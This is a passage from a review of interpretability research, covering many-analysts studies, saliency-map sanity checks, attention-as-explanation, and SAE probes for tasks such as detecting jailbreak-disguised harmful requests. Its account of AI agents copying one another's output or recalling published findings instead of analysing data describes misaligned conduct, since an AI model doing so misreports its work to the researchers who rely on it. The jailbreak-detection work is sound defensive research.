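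Reviewers could rarely spot this from a summary of the final analysis. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent), and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled reports (78 percent). Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, the probability that an analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, and estimate it by having agents sample many paths. On this measure, 13.5 percent of the human immigration analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the distribution. This suggests selection, but only if the agents' paths are a fair sample of what people would reasonably do.

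### Whether agents count as independent teams

There are good reasons to doubt that AI agents can stand in for independent human analysts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes a pilot in which 150 agents, running on two Claude models, tested six hypotheses about stock trading. The agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and each model had stable preferences for particular measures. Written peer review by AI barely changed the spread of their results, but showing the agents the five top-rated reports shrank it substantially, largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied one another's output. Bertran and colleagues reported that some of their agents recalled the published findings on the soccer data instead of analysing them.

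A standard formula shows how much shared habits matter. If every pair of analysts has errors with correlation $\rho$, then averaging $n$ of them is only as informative as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent analysts. With an invented correlation of 0.2, 150 agents are worth about five independent ones, and no number of additional agents would bring the total above five.

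Human teams are not fully independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks and, in the *Nature* study, had read the same paper. But a thousand copies of one model can all have the same blind spot. Agents are therefore more useful for showing that a result is fragile than for certifying that it is robust. If two sound agent analyses reach opposite verdicts, the verdict depends on the analysis, however similar the agents are. Agreement among all the agents, however, may only mean that they tend to choose the same method.

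Agents make multiverse analysis much cheaper. After the pilot, the same researchers had agents carry out the whole procedure on ten published studies, for tens of dollars per paper. The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In two of the papers, no valid specification gave a significant effect in the published direction. However, an AI model decided which specifications were valid, and in three papers it rejected the original researchers' main specification, so these results depend on how good its screening was.

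### Error, ambiguity or real uncertainty

Some disagreement comes from loosely worded questions, as Auspurg and Brüderl argued about the soccer study in 2021. In the stock-trading pilot, for example, agents were asked how trading volume had changed. Some counted shares and others counted dollars, and that choice explained 95 percent of the variance in their answers. The interquartile range was 10.69 percentage points a year overall, but no more than 0.25 among agents that had made the same choice. The two groups had answered different questions, since dollar volume rises with the share price even when the number of shares traded stays the same.

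Engzell raised related concerns about how the immigration study specified its hypothesis. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), the organisers Breznau and Rinke welcomed the points but explained that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They had never set out to find the best test. This defence is fair if the aim is to learn how much a reader should trust a one-sentence finding, but weaker if the spread is supposed to measure uncertainty about a particular effect. More precise questions don't remove all the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity in advance and still got conflicting answers, and Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between beliefs when they fixed it too.

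Mistakes explain some of the rest, as the misread veteran code shows. It is difficult to say how much, because the reviewers in these studies mostly judged descriptions of analyses, and the code can be wrong even when the description is sound. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Among the human experts who reviewed the agents' reports, average agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so there is no sharp line between a mistake and a defensible choice.

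When analysts answer the same question and their mistakes are corrected, the disagreement that remains comes from uncertainty about how to analyse the data. None of these studies cleanly separates that uncertainty from the other two causes. The third DACA round comes closest, and its teams still disagreed about whether the effect was significant.

### The lack of an interpretability study

None of these studies tested a conclusion about an interpretability method. Huntington-Klein and colleagues list earlier many-analysts studies in fields from finance to ecology, and the only one on machine learning concerns model selection. Separate papers have reached conflicting conclusions about the same circuit, but nobody had given the researchers the same dataset and question.

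The percentages from social science cannot serve as estimates for interpretability. Interpretability researchers run experiments, and experimental claims were more robust in the *Nature* study. They can also often generate new test data with little effort. But they choose the layer, the baseline and much else that is already settled for a social scientist working with a finished survey.

The three-round design would transfer well to interpretability. Organisers could first ask teams whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in one particular model, and leave everything else open. In the second round they could fix the metric, the baseline and the amount of tuning allowed for each method, and in the third they could supply the activations and trained SAEs. If the teams disagreed in the first round but agreed in the second, the original question was probably too vague. If they still disagreed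 in the third, the disagreement would have to come from what they did with identical materials, such as how they selected latents or trained their probes.

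## Early verdicts against saliency maps and attention weights

Without a many-analysts study of interpretability, the next best evidence comes from disputes in which critics reran a published experiment with a few choices changed. Two early ones are especially useful. The first began in 2018 over saliency maps for image classifiers, and the second in 2019 over attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word counts in some language-processing networks.

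### The two randomisation tests

Early researchers mostly judged saliency maps by looking at them. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that none of the best-known methods came with a quantitative evaluation. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to address this.

In the parameter test, the researchers replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. They drew a new map after each step. On Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the rest intact.

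In the data test, the researchers shuffled the training labels to destroy their relationship to the images, then trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. For photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions.

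Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, and so did those from GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. It also computes gradients, but it sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network's ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative). For an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, its maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM one, also failed.

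The failed maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no classifier and no training data, so it can't explain what a classifier learned. But people expect a bird classifier to look at the outline of a bird, so they can easily mistake that outline for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues showed how the resemblance can arise in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel in such a network depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and different at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. The resemblance would be weak evidence by itself, since a good classifier may well rely on edges, but it matters because the maps also stayed the same when the learned weights were randomized.

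### When the picture and the numbers disagree

The tests gave no clear verdict on integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline image $b$, usually black, to the real image $x$:

$$(x-b)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla S\big(b+u\,(x-b)\big)\,du.$$

Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the class score, and $\odot$ multiplies the two factors pixel by pixel. With a black baseline, the first factor is the image itself, so a bird in the image can still be recognized after multiplication by random numbers. In the parameter test on Inception v3, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the maps were still similar by SSIM and unsigned rank correlation. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

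Researchers had already disagreed over the choice of measure. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the finding for integrated gradients to two analyst choices, which were dropping the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero in any network because they match the baseline. About 80 percent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and their shared zeros push the unsigned rank correlation towards 1.

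When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as when the image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. Both had helped invent integrated gradients, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown the method to be untrustworthy. They said they had not shown it to be trustworthy either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported the correlation with and without the signs.

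Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the factor $(x-b)$ and found that SSIM on Inception fell by almost half. Rank correlation was near zero with or without the factor. Both versions of the method passed the parameter test on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For text, analysts sum the scores along each word's vector to get one number per word, which mostly cancels the traces of the input.

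The later work on integrated gradients therefore changed the question more than the verdict. The signed scores depend on what the network learned, but a person looking at a map without the signs may not be able to tell. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how people will use the map. Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative scores separately, and agreed that visualisation needed more work.

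### Whether Guided Backpropagation fails on every task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images used in the sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, because even untrained networks of this kind respond to shapes. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

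They therefore rewrote the test to include the task, $t$, on which the network was trained. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map from a random network, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

The original test covered only tasks with ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the altered images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. They also placed photographs of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one object determine the label.

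Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks. In the two-object images, both highlighted the object that mattered, and the maps from random networks looked different. Yona and Greenfeld relied on examples judged by eye, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the model. They accepted that its maps barely change on ordinary images, so their result only partly reverses the earlier verdict, narrowing it to certain combinations of method and task. The revised test is also easy to pass, since a difference on one artificial task can be enough, and Yona and Greenfeld conceded that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

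### Randomising from the top, and rewarding noise

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They ranked the regions of each image by saliency, replaced the highest-ranked ones with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, but worse than both on the parameter test.

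Binder and colleagues blamed the parameter test for two reasons. The first is that randomising from the output layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. The second is that strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay dominant. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations at least ten times as strong as the other's, and random weights give the stronger group a positive contribution, their formula implies that the weaker group outweighs it at most about 3 percent of the time. In networks whose layers have bypass connections, randomising one layer may hardly change the output.

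The other reason is that SSIM rewards noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero and therefore a similarity close to zero, which the parameter test counts as success. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be nothing of the kind.

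The noise argument is a strong reason not to rank methods by their SSIM scores. The argument about surviving layers is less complete, because it can't explain why a map stays the same when every layer is random, as in the X-ray example. Success on the blurring test doesn't contradict the original finding either. A method that mostly traces edges could do well on it because the edges of objects matter to classifiers. Binder and colleagues concluded that the parameter test can show whether randomisation affects a map but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

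In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. Randomising from the input layer up made every method look more sensitive, including Guided Backpropagation, but changed the ranking only slightly. Their first fix was to average the maps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This made gradient methods look worse, as the noise argument predicts, but the largest gap between methods on one network shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34.

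Their second repair drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of a map $e$ from the trained network and a map $\hat{e}$ from a fully random one, and reports the relative increase:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of pixel scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients on this measure. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. All of a map's highlights could move to another part of the image and the score could still be zero, so the second repair measures something different from the original test.

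Hedström and colleagues also scored each test from 0 to 1 on how sensibly it responds to small and large disturbances. Across 16 settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the complexity version between 0.55 and 0.74. One of the two repairs scored highest in every setting, often by a small margin. But in some settings, their complexity test ranked random maps above some real methods.

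All the saliency methods the critics tried changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all of them passed if any change counts as a pass. That is a very weak test, and Adebayo and colleagues had also failed methods that changed, but too little. The critics overturned the ranking of methods and the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. The warning against trusting a map because it looks right still stands, and the dispute over integrated gradients reinforced it.

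Later papers have not always taken these qualifications into account. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeated the original verdict that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original top-down procedure to a new image classifier, found low correlations between maps before and after randomisation, and took this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low correlation is a reason not to reject the maps, but pure noise would also produce it. Researchers now use random-network controls for SAEs as well.

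### Whether attention weights explain predictions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. The attention mechanism gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum

$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

Many papers presented the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that, if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

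The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 across datasets for text classification, question answering and inference. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the averages ran from 0.48 to 0.84. The difference probably arises because, when a network reads a whole text in order, the vector for one word also carries information about its neighbours. A large weight on that vector is therefore weak evidence that the word itself mattered.

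Jain and Wallace tested whether changing the attention weights would change a model's predictions. They first shuffled the weights at random, which often changed the predictions little. Then, keeping the rest of the network fixed, they searched for adversarial weights for each text. These had to differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they have no overlap. Many adversarial weights came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was essentially the same.

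But when a network had predicted from a hospital note that a patient had diabetes, changing its attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that a prediction might have several valid explanations, and that the network's attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

### What the reply changed

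Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) built their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, around that last possibility. They accepted the correlation results and concentrated on the adversarial experiment. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and each prediction is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give about the same prediction.

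Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its attention away. For each text, the training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

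Wiegreffe and Pinter also changed the datasets. They began with six of the binary classification tasks, leaving out question answering and inference, and tested whether each needed attention by making all the weights equal. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100, by less than one point, so they dropped both. The exclusion was fair because it didn't depend on what the adversary did on those datasets, but it narrows the claim to cases where attention improves performance.

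They also retrained the original network with eight random seeds as a baseline for how much attention weights vary. For hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied widely from seed to seed, so finding a very different adversarial set of weights is less impressive there. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short film-review excerpts, the weights were surprisingly stable.

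Even under these stricter rules, the adversary moved the attention by an average divergence of at least 0.4 on all four remaining datasets. F1 fell by less than one point on SST and did not fall on the other three. On the longer film reviews from IMDb, one version reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace's method had considerably exaggerated how easy.

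Their best evidence in favour of attention came from a further test. They gave fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context, and measured its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
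| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets the adversary's weights were much worse. Ordinary attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the original network relied on those words, because a second classifier can benefit from knowing which words matter however the first one made its decision.

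The two adversarial experiments also test different things. Jain and Wallace intervened on a single network and showed that its prediction often didn't depend on where the attention went. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network, which shows that the same predictions can come with different attention, but not that the first network's attention misrepresents that network. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the original experiment detached the attention weights from the rest of the network is fair if the aim is to find a rival explanation that a real network could produce, but it matters less if the aim is only to learn whether the weights affected the output.

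The reply thus partly reversed the earlier verdict and also changed the question, replacing the general claim that attention is not explanation with a narrower one, that attention weights may not be the only faithful account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that, given their own results, anyone looking for one true explanation in the weights should be cautious. They added that if an explanation only has to be plausible to people, the existence of alternatives is no objection, and the way to evaluate it is to ask people.

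Later papers both strengthened and weakened the case against attention as an explanation. According to Chaszczewicz, Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing the words with the largest gradients flipped a network's decision more easily than removing those with the most attention. Vashishth and colleagues argued that the earlier papers had evaluated only one type of task and that attention explains more in other types. Neely and colleagues weakened the part of the original case that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. They found little correlation among a range of importance measures, so attention's disagreement with one of them doesn't show that attention is the one that is wrong.

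*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the trained adversary to question answering and inference, but the method failed to produce different attention there. Attention may be harder to manipulate in those tasks, or the training procedure may not suit them. Researchers were still testing attention-based explanations in 2026, but *LLMs Explain't* criticised one for large language models, which neither of the 2019 papers had studied.

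## Whether sparse autoencoders help in training probes

In the disputes over saliency maps and attention, a second group of researchers changed the first group's choices. With SAE probes, one team did much of the revising itself, and its verdict went from favourable to negative as it changed how it picked the winning method and what it compared SAEs with.

An ordinary, or dense, probe can use every number in an activation vector. An SAE probe uses the SAE's latents, which carry somewhat less information because the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. The team therefore didn't expect SAE probes to outperform dense probes when clean training data were plentiful. It hoped they would do so when data were scarce or misleading, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

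### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some only require detecting a phrase such as "living room" in a text, while others are much harder, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The researchers ran each text through the language model Gemma 2 9B, took the layer 20 activations on the last token, and trained probes on them.

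They used five baseline methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, an ensemble of decision trees, and a small neural network. For an SAE probe, they kept the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those. They set $k$ to 16 or 128 and used dictionaries of three sizes. They scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

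Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who already had the baselines would do better with SAE probes as well. They called their design a "quiver of arrows", each arrow being a probing method. From any set of methods $Q$, a practitioner would choose the one with the best AUC on validation data, which are examples held back from training:

$$p^*(Q)=\arg\max_{p\in Q}\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{val}}_p.$$

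If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain from adding SAE probes is

$$G=\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(B\cup S)}-\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(B)}.$$

The gain is negative when an SAE probe scores best on the validation data but does worse than the best baseline on the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The gain was zero on the other 99 tasks because the procedure chose a baseline, so the average gain could hardly have been large in either direction.

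The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, flipping up to half of the training labels, and testing probes on data unlike their training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these regimes. In the last two regimes, validation performance doesn't reliably predict test performance, so the team dropped the quiver and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

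The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail on unfamiliar data. One latent detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Some details of the quiver worked against SAEs. With very few training examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the team broke ties by choosing an SAE probe, which was then scored on the test data. Having several SAE probes in the quiver also gave them more chances to score well on the validation data by luck. But SAEs still did worse on average when the team compared test scores directly. The negative result also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, in every regime except unfamiliar data, which the team did not repeat on that model.

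### How the verdict changed during the project

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains how several promising results disappeared. After working with about 60 datasets, the team had initially concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, especially when training data were scarce or mislabelled.

One apparent advantage of SAE probes was on very noisy datasets. The team had been picking whichever method scored best on the test data, so a method could win by luck, as in the invented example of the 20 SAE probes. When the team chose by validation score instead, it couldn't reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better. SAE probes still did better on some noisy datasets. A practitioner with clean validation labels might be able to tell which ones, but the validation labels in this experiment were noisy too.

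Another advantage came from pooling, or combining information from all the tokens in a text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on a single dataset. For the SAE probes, they took the maximum of each latent over all tokens, and for the baseline they did the same with each raw activation dimension. That probably weakened the baseline, because a single dimension is unlikely to mean anything by itself.

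Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooled SAE probes on 60 of their datasets. Against baselines that saw only the last token, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The team then gave the baselines a better way to pool. If $X_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the new probe computes

$$\sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(X_t\cdot q)\,(X_t\cdot v),$$

where training sets both $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and $v$, which does the classifying. Both sides could now use either the last token or all of them, and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7 percent.

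Pooling helps SAE probes, but more than half of their apparent gain came from comparing them with baselines that didn't use it. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since on about 60 datasets the fall in win rate from 19.6 to 8.7 percent is only a handful of wins. The win rate also doesn't measure how large the wins were.

The third advantage was finding faults in datasets. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of its "errors" on CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, were sentences that the dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. Three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. In another dataset, of human and AI-written text, a latent that responded to punctuation led the team to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

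Logistic regression could find both faults. On CoLA, most of the sentences it confidently marked as ungrammatical, contrary to their labels, were also mislabelled. For the second dataset, the team ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation. However, the team had already found both faults with SAEs, which made them easier to find again. The team acknowledged that existing SAE tools had made the work considerably easier, and that logistic regression might miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important. The single latent was also much better than logistic regression at classifying the mislabelled CoLA sentences correctly. This evidence better supports the conclusion that other methods can also find such faults than the conclusion that SAEs are no use for finding them.

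### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a narrower test with more direct practical relevance. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, even when disguised by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 from different sources to test how well the probes generalised.

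The researchers trained the probes on four jailbreaks, including a role-play prompt and a string of adversarial characters, and tested them on two new ones. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. They used some of these changes only in the test, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

A dense probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. With more latents, SAE probes became nearly perfect on familiar data but generalised less well than the dense probe. Smith and colleagues write in the summary of their post that probes with about 20 latents do "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar data, but in the detailed results they write that five or more latents largely close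 the gap, though a small one generally remains.

They suspected that the problem was the SAEs' training data, which was ordinary text rather than conversations with the model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to dense probes. Neither training new SAEs entirely on chat data nor adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data did better.

The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations:

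| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Each number is how much worse the probe did than one trained on the original activations. The loss is tiny on familiar test data but 16 to 27 times as large on unfamiliar data. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the restriction to a few latents can't explain the larger loss. The SAEs had discarded, or at least distorted, information that helps a probe generalise.

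Smith and colleagues pointed out that their comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. An early SAE probe relied on a latent for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences, which also kept the dense probe from learning them. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using dense probes alone.

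The task also left SAEs almost no room to beat the baseline, which scored 0.999. A member of the team told Marks that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. That standard is reasonable for a tool that people hoped would decompose activations completely, but it means the experiment tests whether SAEs lose something rather than whether they ever add anything.

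### Objections to the tests

One reader of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objected that Kantamneni and colleagues had used layer 20 for every task. They had chosen it because the baselines did best there on average. But a model may represent some concept with a few latents at a different layer, and a sparse probe at layer 20 would then miss it. A dense probe could still do fairly well by combining many weak clues. The reader suggested adding every method to the quiver at several layers.

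The reply conceded that the choice of layer favoured dense probes somewhat, but predicted that changing it wouldn't make a big difference. Either side could be right, and this is now easy to test because *sae probes*, a software library that packages the benchmark, lets users choose the layer.

The same reader argued that even a perfect SAE could lose if a concept is made of many latents. Entailment between sentences, for example, may not correspond to any small set of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues did find that scores rose with $k$ on almost all their datasets, so the limit of 128 latents may have lowered SAE probes' scores. The reply was that if SAEs capture the model's concepts but not the ones people want to detect, they are much less useful in practice. This reply, like Smith and colleagues' defence of their conclusion, supports only the practical verdict.

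The most fundamental objection is that probing is the wrong use for SAEs. SAEs are attractive mainly because they learn without labels, and so might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Someone who already has labelled examples can train a probe directly on the distinction they care about. A commenter on the DeepMind post imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse on the benchmark, even though it had described the model correctly. The commenter suggested using SAEs to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

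Marks said that a fair test would let people read what the latents mean and discard those irrelevant to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something like this on three tasks with unfamiliar test data, using a language model to rank eight latents by their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on the third. The two gains recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on unfamiliar data. Three tasks are too few to settle whether this approach works, particularly since some of the descriptions were wrong.

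Marks thought SAEs were most promising when no available data can separate the intended concept from a misleading one. In earlier work, he and others had used SAE latents to remove the influence of gender from an occupation classifier, without labels that isolated gender. A critic in the discussion doubted that such cases arise often, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data. Marks noted that deleting gendered words also does well on the occupation task, which weakens the earlier result as evidence for SAEs.

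### A positive result with a different comparison

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested SAE probes on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, using models and SAEs from the same families as Kantamneni and colleagues. Their SAE probes often beat both dense probes and a method that only counts words. In the multilingual experiments, SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for dense probes.

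The studies differed in many of their choices:

| Choice | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the SAE probe sees | Last token, or the maximum over all tokens | Usually the sum over all tokens |
| Latents in the main probes | 16 or 128 | The whole dictionary |
| Values of the latents | Continuous | Usually 1 if the sum exceeds 1, otherwise 0 |
| Dense baseline | Last token, or attention over all tokens | Last token |
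| Score | AUC | F1 |

The most obvious problem with the positive result is that the SAE probe could use every token while the dense probe could use only one. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that much of an apparent SAE advantage disappeared when they corrected the same imbalance. They also found that converting latents to zeros and ones made their pooled probes worse. But they used 128 latents and took the maximum of each over tokens, so they didn't reproduce the method that had worked for Gallifant and colleagues, which uses every latent in the dictionary and sums each over tokens.

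Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. Both teams tried pooling, and their tasks, latents and classifiers also differed. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that finding the cause would require holding the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed while varying the pooling, latent selection and classifier capacity. The weaker baseline is therefore a good reason to doubt the positive result, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole result.

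Which method did better also depended on how Gallifant and colleagues summarised their results. When they trained probes in one language and tested them in another, probes on the full dictionary reached the highest scores, but probes on a few selected latents had a higher average and varied less. The average matters more to someone who must choose a method before seeing the test results.

One of their experiments comes close to what the commenter on the DeepMind post wanted. They used the latents to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. When the question came with the right background text, the F1 was above 0.8, and SAE probes generally beat dense ones. Latents from a much smaller model predicted the larger model's success nearly as well as its own latents did. These results suggest that predicting behaviour may suit SAEs better than some other tasks, but the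 dense probe again used only the last token.

### Probing for features that are known to exist

Nobody can check whether an SAE has found the right concepts in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore built *SynthSAEBench* from artificial activations, which they generated from 16,384 features with known directions. They represented these features in 768 dimensions, made some tend to occur together, and arranged many in hierarchies, the way "dog" belongs under "animal". They also hoped to get steadier scores than those from benchmarks on real models, which vary a good deal between runs.

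They trained five kinds of SAE, matched each latent to the feature whose direction was most similar, and measured how well the latent's activity indicated when that feature was present. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of detections that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of occurrences detected):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

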